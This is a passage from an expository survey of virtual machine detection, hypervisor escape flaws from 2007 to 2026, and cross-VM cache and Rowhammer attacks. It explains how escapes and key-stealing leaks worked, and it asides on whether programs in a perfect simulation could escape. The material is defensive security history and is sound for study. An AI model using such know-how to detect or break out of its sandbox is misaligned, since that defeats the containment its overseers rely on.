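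Rutkowska's main objection was that the guest needs to know how long the work should have taken. Processors differ in speed, and a hypervisor can misreport which one is present. Peter Teoh suggested also timing a second set of operations that normally take as long but do not trap. A large difference between the two times would then be suspicious on any processor. Rutkowska accepted the point but doubted that anyone would tolerate running such tests all day. Automated time servers would remove most of that inconvenience.

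### Gueron and Seifert's proof

Two years later, Gueron and Seifert (2009) published a proof that seemed to show the opposite. In *On the impossibility of detecting Virtual Machine monitors*, they asked whether a program can determine if it is running in a virtual machine or on a real one. They proved that this problem is "not decidable" under "a classical VM model", meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

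The result depends on the model. The best-known classical model is in Popek and Goldberg's *Formal Requirements for Virtualizable Third Generation Architectures*, and its equivalence requirement gives a simple argument against detection. Suppose a program is meant to halt with a 1 in memory if there is a hypervisor and a 0 if there is not. Equivalence means that the program halts in corresponding states on the real and virtual machines, so it leaves the same digit on both and must be wrong on one of them.

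But Popek and Goldberg made exceptions for timing and the availability of resources, so a program that can measure either may get different results on a real machine and a virtual one. Garfinkel and colleagues describe both of these differences and two others, in processors and devices, which arise because commercial hypervisors do not fully meet the equivalence requirement. They were writing about commercial hypervisors, and Gueron and Seifert about an idealized one, so both can be right.

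Undecidability doesn't rule out tests that work in practice, since a test can work on every hypervisor now in use and still fail on some possible one. Finding a discrepancy is good evidence of a hypervisor, but finding none doesn't show that the machine is real, because the guest may have missed something.

*On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* adds timing to the model. Its proof that no hypervisor can be both indistinguishable and free of overhead relies on nesting. If such a hypervisor existed, it could run inside itself without limit, and no layer could add any overhead, which is impossible on a finite machine. The proof does not show that a guest can always detect the overhead. A guest with no outside clock and no accurate knowledge of the hardware may have nothing to compare its running time with.

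### Attempts at concealment since 2009

Later practical evidence favours the view of Garfinkel and colleagues. *Detecting Hardware-Assisted Virtualization* (2016) describes tests on 31 public services that run suspected malware in a sandbox and report what it does. The tests detected all 31. They also detected a commercial sandbox with features meant to prevent detection, using its hypervisor's effects on the processor's caches. The operators of the public services had strong reason to hide their virtual machines, but still could not do so after ten years of hardware support for virtualization.

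Analysts often inspect a guest's memory from outside, which briefly pauses the guest, and malware with an accurate clock can notice the pause. *Mitigation of the impact of VMI Pauses on Multi-core VMs* (2025) has the smaller aim of hiding these pauses in guests with several processors, and leaves detection of the virtual machine itself out of scope.

That is a sensible place to draw the line if most malware now runs whether or not it is in a virtual machine. Garfinkel and colleagues predicted this in 2007. Businesses were moving their servers into virtual machines, so malware that did not run in one would miss many of its most valuable targets. In the Tom's Hardware interview, Rutkowska was asked whether home computers could protect themselves by pretending to be virtual machines. Rutkowska similarly replied that malware writers would soon stop avoiding virtual machines, so the trick would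 offer no lasting protection.

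## Since 2007: escapes through errors in hypervisor code

As businesses moved their servers into virtual machines, attackers had more reason to look for ways to escape them. In 2007 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, tested several hypervisors against a hostile guest, and all of them failed. Many of the errors were in code that imitates devices, a job that Intel's and AMD's extensions had left to software.

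A perfect simulation would have no programming errors, so a program inside it could not escape this way. The history of real hypervisors gives some idea of how hard such errors are to avoid.

### Where guest input reaches the hypervisor

Hypervisor code has to handle input from the guest mainly in these places:

- Imitated devices: an operating system expects a disk, a network card and a screen, so code on the host behaves like them and responds to the guest's commands.
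- Memory management: the hypervisor has to keep its address tables up to date as the guest's memory changes.
- Hypercalls: a guest can call the hypervisor directly, for example to share a page of memory with another guest.

On Linux hosts, two pieces of software usually do this work. KVM, a hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, runs the guest, manages its memory and imitates a few devices that have to be fast. It is unrelated to the KVM/370 of the 1970s. A separate program, often QEMU, imitates the other devices, and each guest has its own copy of that program. An attacker who exploits an error in QEMU gets QEMU's privileges on the host, which the operator can restrict. An error in KVM can give the attacker control of the host's kernel, and therefore of every other guest on the machine.

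### What happens when a guest reads its disk

Suppose a program in a guest opens a photo. On a typical KVM host, the request goes through these steps:

1. The guest's kernel works out which blocks of its disk hold the photo. It writes a request in its own memory, giving the first block, the number of blocks and the address where the data should go.
2. The guest's kernel writes to an imitated register to signal that a request is waiting. This causes an exit to KVM.
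3. KVM identifies the register and alerts the device program.
4. The device program copies the request out of the guest's memory and checks it.
5. The guest's disk is really a file on the host, so the device program asks the host's kernel to read part of that file.
6. The device program puts the data in the guest's memory and marks the request as complete.
7. KVM sends the guest an interrupt through an imitated interrupt controller, and the guest's kernel passes the photo to the program.

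The checks in step 4 are easy to get wrong. Suppose the disk has 1,000 blocks, numbered from 0, and the guest asks for eight blocks starting at block 996. Only the first four exist, so the code has to check where the request ends as well as where it starts. It finds the end by adding the length to the starting block, but the computer stores the sum in a fixed number of digits. If the guest gives an enormous length, the sum can wrap round to a small number that passes the check. The code must check the address for the data just as carefully, or the device program may write the photo over its own memory.

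A guest with several processors can change a request while the device program is working on it, so the program has to copy the request first, then check and use only the copy. It also has to handle sequences of requests that no normal guest would send, such as a disk reset halfway through a read. If the code frees memory that another part of the hypervisor is still using, the guest may be able to influence what goes there next.

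All this is for one read by an honest guest, and a virtual machine has many other functions.

### Errors in imitated hardware, 2007 to 2015

Ormandy tested products including QEMU and VMware's hypervisor by reading the source code where it was available and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input and watching for crashes. One tool ran random instructions inside the guest, and another sent random values to its imitated devices. In QEMU, some of the errors were in an imitated graphics card and an imitated network card.

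Some errors only crashed the virtual machine, but others could have let a guest run code on the host. Ormandy advised operators to treat a virtual machine as a service that an attacker might take over, run it with as little privilege as possible, and turn off emulated devices they did not need. The advice still holds. Random testing was fairly crude, yet it found errors in every product, which suggests that nobody had tested them hard before.

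In 2009 Kostya Kortchinsky of the security company Immunity demonstrated a complete escape, called Cloudburst, from VMware Workstation. A guest could use VMware's virtual graphics card to make the host copy rectangles from one part of the screen to another. The host's code did not check the coordinates properly, so a guest could read and write host memory outside the area used for the screen. The flaw also affected ESX, VMware's hypervisor for company servers. VMware had fixed the code that April, a few months before the demonstration.

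The best-known error in an imitated device is VENOM, which Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike disclosed in May 2015. It was in QEMU's floppy disk controller and dated from 2004. The controller stored each command's bytes in a fixed-size buffer. It returned to the start of the buffer after most commands but not after two of them, so further bytes could be written past the buffer's end. The fix kept the write position inside the buffer.

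In 2015, many products still gave each new virtual machine a floppy drive by default, though hardly anyone used floppy disks. On Xen and QEMU, a separate bug kept the floppy controller active even after an administrator had removed the drive. Xen, KVM and VirtualBox all used QEMU's controller code, so the flaw affected all three. VMware's and Microsoft's hypervisors did not use that code and were not affected. CrowdStrike knew of no attacks that had used the flaw.

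### The VMware flaws that attackers used

Few real attacks through hypervisor errors have become public. The clearest case is from March 2025, when VMware's owner, Broadcom, disclosed three flaws that Microsoft had reported. Broadcom said it had information suggesting that attackers had already used them.

Two of the flaws were in convenience features that VMware had added for communication between guest and host. In one, the guest could change a value after the host program serving the virtual machine had checked it but before the program used it. This could let an administrator of the guest run code in that program. In the other, the code for shared folders could reveal some of the program's memory. The third flaw let an attacker who already controlled the host program write to the host's kernel.

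VMware had confined the host program, so an attacker also needed the third flaw to take over the whole machine. Broadcom fixed all three flaws with updates and offered no other remedy. In January 2026 the security company Huntress described attack tools that it had found during an intrusion the month before. The tools probably used the same flaws, and dates in their files suggested that someone had been developing them in February 2024, more than a year before the disclosure of the flaws.

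### Flaws in nested virtualization, 2026

In 2026 researchers disclosed a series of flaws in KVM itself. Most affected only hosts that let a guest run its own hypervisor, a feature Digital left out of its VAX kernel.

Januscape, a flaw in KVM's code for shadow page tables, became public on 6 July. Shadow page tables are the hypervisor's translated copies of a guest's page tables, and KVM saves time by reusing existing shadow pages when it can. According to University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, KVM checked that a page belonged to the right place in memory but did not check its role, which records how the guest uses it. A one-line fix added the missing check. *Januscape* (Paganini, 2026) traces the error to August 2010, so it had been in the kernel for about 16 years.

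According to the Michigan notice, nested virtualization forces KVM back to this old code even on hosts with nested paging. An attacker also needs root (full administrative control) inside the guest, which anyone who rents a virtual machine normally has.

Accounts of the damage differ. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, writes that the published demonstration crashed the host, and that some reports claimed a full exploit existed. The Michigan notice states that an attacker could run code on the host with full privileges. Google paid $250,000 for the flaw, according to the Ars Technica headline *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks. On 11 July, Arnold listed fixes as pending for all seven Ubuntu releases covered and advised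 operators to turn off nested virtualization in the meantime.

Another flaw, Zapscape, was in the same part of KVM and also needed nested virtualization. According to GajShield, a security company, the public demonstration of Zapscape used root privileges to create a file on the host, which is much more serious than a crash.

The next flaw, CVE-2026-89775, was in KVM's newer code for ARM processors. The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) reports that Hyunwoo Kim, who had also published Januscape, disclosed it on 16 September. When a guest arranged its memory in a certain way, KVM calculated a size as zero and failed to clear old address translations from the processor. The guest could then still read and write a page that the host had taken back. Few hosts were at risk, because nested virtualization on ARM is experimental and off by default.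 Nobody had published code to exploit the flaw or reported an attack.

CVE-2026-99312, which became public on 18 November, was shown to reach much further. Oren Yomtov of Terra Security rented a virtual machine from the cloud provider DigitalOcean and read about 127 gigabytes of the host's memory from inside it. On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' virtual machines. The processor finds a guest's page table through a pointer. According to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), if a certain reset signal stopped a nested guest, KVM failed to restore the outer guest's pointer. This left it pointing to memory that the kernel had already freed, and the processor used whatever was there as the page table.

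The test on DigitalOcean's server only read memory. Terra's researchers tested writing on their own machine, changing 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory. The flaw affected only AMD hosts with nested virtualization enabled, a setup that many of the cloud providers they surveyed did not have. KVM's maintainers learned of the flaw on 21 October and merged a fix on 2 November. DigitalOcean patched its hosts without interrupting customers.

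Red Hat gave the flaw a preliminary rating of 5.6 out of 10, assuming it could only disrupt service. The kernel's security team rated it 8.8, and the test at DigitalOcean supports the higher figure. There were no reports of attacks, but also no guidance on how to detect past ones, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none occurred.

### Flaws that any guest could reach

Turning off nested virtualization would have protected a host from all four of those flaws, but not from ITScape, which affected ARM hosts whether or not they used the feature.

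ITScape was an error in the code KVM uses to imitate an interrupt controller for ARM guests. KVM counts how many parts of its code are using an item and frees the item when the count reaches zero. With unlucky timing, it could subtract the same use twice and free an item still in use. According to *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)* by VirtFusion, which makes software for hosting companies, developers introduced the error in April 2024 and merged a fix on 5 June 2026. VirtFusion warns that an attacker could run code on the host with full privileges, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46316* gives the main effect as instability or a crash. Both can be true, because turning damaged memory into control of a machine often takes a lot of skill. Operators could not switch the component off, since ARM guests depend on it for interrupts, so they had to install the fix and restart their hosts.

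PwnEscape, disclosed in October, was an error in the host kernel's networking code, not in a hypervisor. The cloud company Vercel runs each customer's code in its own virtual machine under Firecracker, Amazon's small hypervisor. Packets that a guest sends to the network pass through the host kernel, and each can come with the position where its checksum belongs. The kernel did not check that this position was outside the packet's header, so it could overwrite the header and later rely on the damaged version. Wallen's *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability* quotes a message from Michael Tsirkin, who wrote the fix, saying that the error could "cause a bunch of mischief".

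The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the researcher, Paulos Yibelo, could read host memory on Vercel's live service. Each packet could return about 32 bytes, the length of a 256-bit encryption key, and a guest could keep sending packets. Yibelo crashed a host and ran code on one only in the laboratory, on machines set up to match Vercel's. Vercel found no sign that anyone had read a customer's files or secrets. Neither account mentions nested virtualization as a condition.

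Tsirkin's repair checks the location at five places in the networking code. It is deliberately partial, and Tsirkin called it "a defence in depth measure". Many other companies run the same networking code on their hosts, so Vercel described the flaw as a risk to shared infrastructure in general.

Two flaws in Xen's grant copy operation followed on 3 November. The operation copies data between guests after checking that each has given permission. The Hacker News' *Xen Hypervisor Flaws Let One Malicious VM Read and Write* (2026) explains that Xen reused earlier checks when it copied several pieces of data within the same page, even in some cases where it should have checked again. A malicious guest could therefore read and write other guests' memory, including that of dom0, the privileged guest that manages the rest.

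Every version of Xen since 4.6, released in 2015, had the flaws. The project behind Qubes OS, a desktop system that uses Xen to isolate a user's activities from each other, reported that all its supported configurations were affected, so the flaws did not depend on an unusual feature. The Xen Project published patches for versions 4.17 and later and knew of no other protection. A day later, three Debian releases were still vulnerable.

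Several of these errors came from shortcuts that save time. KVM reused a shadow page after too few checks, and Xen reused a permission check that no longer applied. KVM on ARM skipped clearing old translations when a calculation gave zero. A hypervisor that repeated every check would avoid such errors but would be slower.

### Fewer devices and less code

The simplest protection is to include less code. Firecracker emulates a network card, a disk and very little else. It has a keyboard controller only so that a guest can signal a reset, and it has no floppy drive, so it could not have had VENOM. Agache, Brooker and colleagues gave its size in 2020 as about 50,000 lines of code. E2B, a company that sells sandboxes for AI systems, puts QEMU at nearly 2 million lines.

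Having few features also helped in 2026. An analysis also titled *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)* found that Firecracker up to version 1.12.1 did not include the component that ITScape affected. Most of the other software it examined lacked this protection.

The difference in size overstates the difference in safety, because Firecracker relies on KVM and the rest of the host's Linux kernel, which make up most of the trusted computing base. In 2020 KVM alone had about 120,000 lines of code, more than twice as many as Firecracker. PwnEscape got past a Firecracker boundary without exploiting any error in Firecracker.

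Andronchik and Lokhmakov also found that a single measure was not enough to compare the sandboxes they tested. Small virtual machines, gVisor and containers differed clearly from one another on every aspect of design, but products of the same type did not. The type of sandbox an operator chooses may therefore matter more than the brand.

### Confining the device program

Operators can also limit the damage in case device code fails. QEMU and Firecracker run as ordinary processes, so the host's kernel can sandbox them like any other program. Firecracker's developers start it with few privileges, a restricted view of the host's files and a filter on system calls. In 2020 the filter allowed 24 calls, compared with 84 for gVisor.

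An attacker who takes over a confined device program needs a second flaw to go further, as in the VMware attacks. This makes escape harder, sometimes much harder, but confinement doesn't protect against errors in KVM or the host's networking code, which already run with full privilege. Moving code from the kernel into a confined process would protect the kernel from more errors, but it would add switches between the two, which take time. KVM imitates the interrupt controller in the kernel because guests use it so often.

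### Memory-safe languages

Most of QEMU is written in C, which lets a program write past the end of a buffer or use memory it has already freed. Firecracker is written in Rust, which rejects most such programs before they run. In Rust, a mistake like the one in VENOM would normally stop the program instead of damaging its memory.

Even a hypervisor written in a memory-safe language can contain memory errors. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found one in such a hypervisor. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explains that these languages let programmers turn off the checks for selected pieces of code, which Rust programmers mark with the word "unsafe". A hypervisor needs such code because it has to work directly with the addresses that the hardware uses.

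The error, in one of these unchecked pieces, let a malicious guest write into the memory of the hypervisor's process on the host. An attacker could easily have used it to crash the process. The model did not manage to build a working escape, though Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw might serve as one part of a longer attack. They did not name the product because its developers had not yet fixed the flaw, so the finding is hard for outsiders to judge.

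A memory-safe language would also have done little about some of the year's other flaws. Its rules protect the hypervisor's own data, but a compiler treats an entry in a guest's page table as an ordinary number and cannot check whether it gives the guest a page belonging to someone else. Xen's outdated permission check was a mistake in reasoning, which a programmer can make in any language.

### Paying people to look

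Companies also pay outsiders to find flaws before attackers do, as with Google's $250,000 for Januscape. Vercel offered a total of $1 million in a public challenge to break its sandbox, and Yibelo received $50,000 for PwnEscape. VMware's ESXi was a target in May 2026 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays for demonstrations on current software. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports $908,750 in prizes over the first two days for 39 previously unknown flaws in products of all kinds.

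A large prize that nobody wins is some evidence that a product is hard to break, because it gives skilled people a reason to try. But bounties only attract people willing to report what they find. If Huntress read the dates correctly, whoever built the VMware tools kept the flaws secret for over a year.

### Weaker code or better searching

The age of the errors suggests that so many escapes were found in six months because people had become better at finding existing errors, not because hypervisors were getting worse. If the code were getting worse, most of the flaws should be recent, but Januscape dates from 2010 and the Xen flaws from 2015, so they had all been in the code for about a decade or more by 2026.

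AI accounts for part of the change. The Xen Project credited Anthropic with finding the November flaws using its Claude model. Yibelo's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning tool for PwnEscape, while people directed the work and tested the results on real kernels. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a program's source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. They had the model rate how likely each file was to contain a flaw, then assigned a separate copy of the model to each promising file. In a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found several dozen flaws, including one that was 27 years old. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total.

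Human reviewers could have found these errors too, but few people have the skill and patience to read every file in a kernel, which a model can do repeatedly. This makes it more likely that the rise in discoveries comes from better searching, though the larger rewards probably also helped.

But new code also adds errors. ITScape came from a change made in 2024, and CVE-2026-89775 from support for nested virtualization on ARM that was added to Linux in 2025. CVE-2026-99312 came from a 2022 fix for another nested-virtualization security flaw, which changed how KVM handled a reset but did not account for the page-table pointer. For Januscape, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026) records that developers had already fixed a closely related error in the same code, and that "a similar hole however remains".

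Faulty repairs alone would not stop hypervisors from improving. If a proportion *r* of repairs each introduce one new flaw, then removing *N* flaws takes about

*N* / (1 − *r*) repairs.

If there are 100 flaws and one repair in 20 is bad, fixing them all takes about 105 repairs. New features are a bigger problem because developers can keep adding them for as long as people use the product.

How many flaws remain is harder to say. One way to estimate it comes from ecologists, who count animals by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one team finds *a* flaws, another independently finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists, the total is roughly

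*a* × *b* / *c*.

If two teams found 20 and 10 flaws, with five in common, the estimated total would be about 40. At least one such overlap exists, because the company CodeAnt AI independently reported the Xen problem after Anthropic did, but one is far too few for an estimate. The method also underestimates the total when both teams use similar tools, because they tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

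Carlini and colleagues expect AI searching to favour defenders in the long run, as fuzzing did, because developers will be able to find errors before releasing their code, but they expect a difficult period first. In April, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that the model had found. Hypervisor operators face the same delay. The Xen Project's advisory has no repair for versions 4.6 to 4.16, which the project no longer supports, so hosts still running them remain exposed to a publicly known flaw.

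## Since 2009: leaks through shared caches and memory

Every escape disclosed in 2026 depended on a programming error that developers could fix. Even if a hypervisor had no errors, its guests would still share a processor and memory chips, and a guest can learn about its neighbours from how quickly that hardware responds. Researchers have studied such leaks in commercial clouds since 2009, using techniques that first worked between two programs on one processor core.

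### Cached and uncached reads

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data close to the processor. Suppose a read takes 50 processor cycles if the data is in the cache and 250 if it has to come from main memory. A program can tell which happened by timing its read, and a fast read means that something used the data recently.

A program can also learn about a neighbour's activity by timing reads of data that only the program uses. The cache has limited room, so when the neighbour loads data, it pushes out some of the program's data. The program's next read of that data takes 250 cycles instead of 50. Spectre, the speculative-execution leak disclosed in 2018, uses the same kind of timing in its last step.

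Programs inside a perfect simulation could not time the host's cache in this way, because their clock would follow the simulation's own rules.

### How a correct calculation reveals a key

Encryption software is the usual target, because a few hundred leaked bits can be enough to break it. Several common systems decrypt a message by raising a number to a secret power. A standard method works through the secret's binary digits from left to right. It squares the running result for every digit, and if the digit is 1, it also multiplies by the original number. To raise *b* to the power 13, which is 1101 in binary, it starts from 1 and does the following:

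- Digit 1: square and multiply, giving *b*.
- Digit 1: square and multiply, giving *b*³.
- Digit 0: square only, giving *b*⁶.
- Digit 1: square and multiply, giving *b*¹³.

The answer is correct, but the order of the operations reveals the secret. Squaring and multiplying often use different code or working memory, so they affect the cache differently. A program that can track those effects can work out its digits.

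### Two programs on one core

*Cache Missing for Fun and Profit* (Percival, 2005) demonstrated a leak through shared caches on an Intel Pentium 4 with Hyper-Threading, a feature that lets one processor core run two programs at once. When the programs cooperated, they could pass 400 kilobytes per second, about 32,000 times the Orange Book's guideline of 100 bits per second.

Percival then had one program spy on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it used a 1,024-bit RSA key. OpenSSL did the calculation in two halves, each with a secret 512-bit exponent. The order of squarings and multiplications revealed about 200 bits of each exponent, and traces of which stored numbers OpenSSL used in the multiplications revealed about 110 more. With about 310 of the 512 bits known, breaking the key was easy. Percival had kept other activity on the computer to a minimum, and noted that an attacker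 might otherwise need several attempts.

Taking away the clock would not help on a computer with several processors, because a second program could act as a clock by counting. Percival preferred to change the software so that it would take the same steps and make the same memory accesses for every key. This might slow RSA by as little as 10%. But OpenSSL's code for arithmetic on large numbers contained over a thousand "if" statements, and someone would have to check them all. In the meantime, Percival recommended that operating systems run only one program on each core at a time.

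### Finding a target on Amazon's cloud

Percival's spy program was already running on the victim's computer. In a cloud, an attacker can rent a virtual machine but cannot ask the provider to put it on the same physical computer as a particular victim's. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) measured how much of an obstacle this was on Amazon's EC2 service, which used the Xen hypervisor.

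Their simplest approach was to rent many virtual machines. Over 18 days, 1,785 virtual machines landed beside 141 of 1,686 public web servers, or 8.4%. The group did much better against targets that had recently started, because Amazon tended to put machines started at about the same time on the same servers. With 20 virtual machines, costing a few dollars, they landed beside a chosen target in about 40% of attempts. Most of these targets were the group's own, but they also reached demonstration servers run by two companies.

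They learned only fairly crude information there and recovered no encryption keys. They could detect when a neighbouring web server was busy and roughly how much traffic it had. Their cache channel between two cooperating virtual machines carried about 0.2 bits per second, a tiny fraction of Percival's rate. They also detected the timing of keystrokes in a neighbouring machine, missing only 5%, but they did this on an idle computer of their own.

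Ristenpart and colleagues thought that providers could make targets harder to find, but that this might only slow a determined attacker. They recommended letting customers pay for servers that nobody else could use.

### The first key taken across virtual machines

Zhang, Juels and colleagues (2012), in *Cross-VM Side Channels and Their Use to Extract Private Keys*, recovered a whole private key from a neighbouring guest. They also used Xen, but in a laboratory. Each core has its own fastest caches, so the attacker had to take turns with the victim on the same core. Xen normally switched guests every 30 milliseconds, which would have allowed fewer than ten observations during the target calculation of about 200 milliseconds. But they found that Xen's scheduling rules let one guest interrupt another far more often.

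The measurements were noisy, and 98% of the victim's activity had nothing to do with the secret. The group therefore observed the same calculation many times and combined the fragments, partly by majority vote. Lampson had pointed out in 1973 that noise does not stop a sender who can repeat the message, and here the victim repeated it unintentionally. After about six hours of measurement, the attacker had fewer than 10,000 possible keys left to try. Under a stricter scheduling setting, this took about 45 hours.

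Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their setup helped the attacker. The victim decrypted messages constantly, and other work kept the processor busy in a way that often put attacker and victim on the same core. Less frequent decryption would have slowed the attack, but they did not think it would have prevented it.

### Memory deduplication

Guests on one host often hold identical data. If ten guests run the same operating system and each has the same gigabyte of system files in memory, the host uses ten gigabytes to store one. Memory deduplication frees the other nine gigabytes. The hypervisor looks for identical pages, usually blocks of four kilobytes, keeps one copy of each and points all the guests to it.

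The guests can safely read this copy, but a write by one guest must not change what the others read. If a guest tries to write to a merged page, the processor traps, and the hypervisor gives that guest a private copy before the write goes ahead. This is called copy-on-write.

Copying a shared page before a write takes time. A guest can create a page of its own, wait for the hypervisor to look for duplicates, and then time a write to the page. An unusually slow write suggests that another guest has an identical page. If the page comes from a particular version of a program, that other guest probably has the same version. Yarom and Falkner's *FLUSH+RELOAD* cites earlier work that used such delays to identify operating systems and applications in other guests.

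### Flush+Reload

Their own technique, published in 2014, combined merged pages with the processor's last-level cache, which all the cores on a chip share, so the attacker and victim no longer had to take turns on one core. Since both used the same copy of a program's code, the attacker could tell from a fast read of part of it that the victim had just run that part. Fast and slow reads were easy to tell apart. On one test machine, cached reads took about 44 cycles and nearly all reads from memory took 270 to 290.

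The target was GnuPG, a program for encrypting and signing email. The attacker, working from another virtual machine, recovered an average of 96.7% of the secret bits from a single signature or decryption, and never less than 90%. Combining two signatures was enough to recover the key, whereas Zhang and colleagues had needed hours of measurements.

The test machines were otherwise idle, and Yarom and Falkner expected other activity to reduce the quality of the results. The technique also depended on how Intel's caches worked and did not seem to work on AMD's newer processors. Yarom and Falkner advised public clouds to turn deduplication off. GnuPG's developers changed the program to multiply for every digit and discard the result when the digit was 0, which hid the order of operations but required extra work.

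### The last-level cache attacks of 2015

Cache attacks remained possible with deduplication turned off. In *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical*, Liu, Yarom and colleagues described an attack that needed neither shared memory nor a shared core. The attacker watched for its own data being pushed out of the last-level cache. They considered this more realistic than Flush+Reload because they knew of no cloud provider that let customers share memory pages.

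The last-level cache is much larger and slower than the caches inside a core, so the attacker first had to find the few parts of it that the victim's calculation affected. The group tested a newer version of GnuPG that used the same code for squaring and multiplying but still looked up stored numbers according to the digits of the key, and those lookups left traces. The attack recovered keys in 12 minutes on a desktop computer and 27 minutes on a server, plus about ten minutes of manual analysis. It took seconds against older versions of GnuPG.

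Liu and colleagues gave the developers a fix that made the lookups independent of the key. They also wanted a more general defence, since the next program might leak differently. Keeping customers on separate processors would work, but it would lose much of the saving that makes clouds cheap. Dividing the cache between guests would let them share a processor, although it can waste memory and slow programs down.

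### Quiet laboratories and busy clouds

One objection to these experiments is that the conditions were too easy. The computers were running little else, the researchers knew which program to watch, and that program often repeated the same calculation for as long as they liked. A real server has many customers, and few of them run programs that repeat a calculation for as long as an attacker needs.

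Some evidence came within months, when Worcester Polytechnic Institute announced that its researchers were the first to obtain RSA keys from a virtual machine in Amazon's public cloud (WPI, 2015). According to Ars Technica, they used one virtual machine to recover a full 2,048-bit key from another, and they controlled both. Amazon had blocked the placement methods of 2009, but the researchers found other ways to tell when two virtual machines were on the same server. A related paper, *Cache Attacks Enable Bulk Key Recovery on the Cloud*, reported that 55% of users in one Amazon region ran outdated encryption libraries prone to leaks, so an attacker who didn't need a particular user's key would have had many targets.

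Clouds then became harder to attack, partly because many programs now run for only minutes at a time and Intel redesigned the caches in its server processors. In *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) measured background activity on Google's Cloud Run service. This activity touched a given part of the last-level cache 11.5 times per millisecond, compared with 0.29 on a quiet computer in their laboratory. The rate was almost as high between three and five in the morning.

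The objection was right about the older techniques. The best existing method for preparing the attack succeeded 98.8% of the time in the laboratory but only 56% of the time on Cloud Run. Preparing to watch the whole cache would have taken over 14 hours, but Cloud Run stops a program after at most an hour.

The group dealt with the noise mainly by making its tests faster. At 11.5 disturbances per millisecond, a test that lasts 4.6 milliseconds is disturbed about 53 times, while one that lasts 0.13 milliseconds is disturbed once or twice. Faster methods cut the preparation from 14 hours to 2.4 minutes. Once the attacker was on the victim's server, a complete attack took about 19 seconds. It typically recovered 81% of the bits of the one-time secret numbers that the victim used to sign messages. Enough of those bits, collected over several signatures, can reveal the signing key.

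Noise is therefore a weak defence, as the theory suggests. The objection about known targets is stronger. Zhao and colleagues chose a signing program with a known leak, could trigger it with requests, and relied on earlier work to get onto the right server. Software that handles every key the same way would have given them much less to measure.

Providers have closed some of the routes. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that Amazon's virtual machines keep their own cores for as long as they run, except for a cheaper type meant for occasional bursts of work. AWS also does not let virtual machines share memory pages. Together, these measures block attacks like those of Percival and of Zhang and colleagues, as well as Flush+Reload. Smaller virtual machines may still share a last-level cache, depending on the processor. According to Zhao and colleagues, Amazon dismisses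 attacks through that cache as impractical in its security document. Their result on Google's cloud casts doubt on that as a general rule, though they did not test Amazon's.

### Rowhammer

A guest can learn about another guest through shared caches, and may also be able to change that guest's data through Rowhammer, the fault in memory chips that defeated Native Client in 2015.

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip normally refreshes every row about every 64 milliseconds. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program opens the same row often enough between refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose its charge, which may flip the bit it stores. In 2014 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel reported such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules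 they tested. The problem grew as manufacturers packed smaller cells closer together.

Page tables don't protect against this, because the fault depends on which rows are next to each other on the chip. A guest can stay within its own memory and still disturb a row that belongs to someone else.

### Flip Feng Shui

A random bit flip is more likely to crash a neighbouring virtual machine than to help an attacker. In 2016 researchers from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and KU Leuven showed how an attacker could target the flips using deduplication, which merges identical memory pages. Their technique, Flip Feng Shui, gave the attacking guest some influence over where the victim's data sat in physical memory, so the data could end up where the attacker knew a particular bit would flip.

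Copy-on-write should have protected the merged page, but it works by trapping writes. The processor executed no write to this page, so there was no trap and no private copy, and the victim kept using the altered data.

In one test, the researchers changed a public key that the victim used to decide who could log in. An RSA key is hard to break because its main number is the product of two very large primes. Changing one bit gives a different number, which is often much easier to factor. The researchers could then calculate a matching private key and log in. In another test, they made the victim accept software updates from the wrong source.

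This was an escape that needed no error in the hypervisor's code, but it did need vulnerable memory and deduplication between guests. The researchers demonstrated it on their own machines. Amazon says its cloud never merges customers' pages, which would block this route but would not repair vulnerable memory.

### Newer memory and graphics processors

Manufacturers added circuits to the next generation of memory, DDR4, to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and in 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich and their colleagues reported flipped bits in all 40 DDR4 modules they tested.

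DDR5, the current standard in most new computers, has stronger protection. In September 2025 a team from ETH Zurich and Google got past it with an attack called Phoenix, which flipped bits in all 15 modules they tested. SK Hynix made all 15, so the result does not show that every DDR5 module is vulnerable. On an ordinary desktop, Phoenix gave an unprivileged program full control in under two minutes. Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped the attack but slowed the test computer by about 8%.

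Graphics processors, which run most AI systems, have their own memory. In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto produced the first Rowhammer errors in this kind of processor, on an NVIDIA A6000. They found only eight flipped bits, but a single one could reduce the accuracy of an image-recognition model from 80% to less than 1%. In the attack, the attacker and victim share a graphics processor, as some cloud services allow. The researchers found no errors on NVIDIA's A100, which uses a different kind of memory. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits but can slow some AI work by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory.

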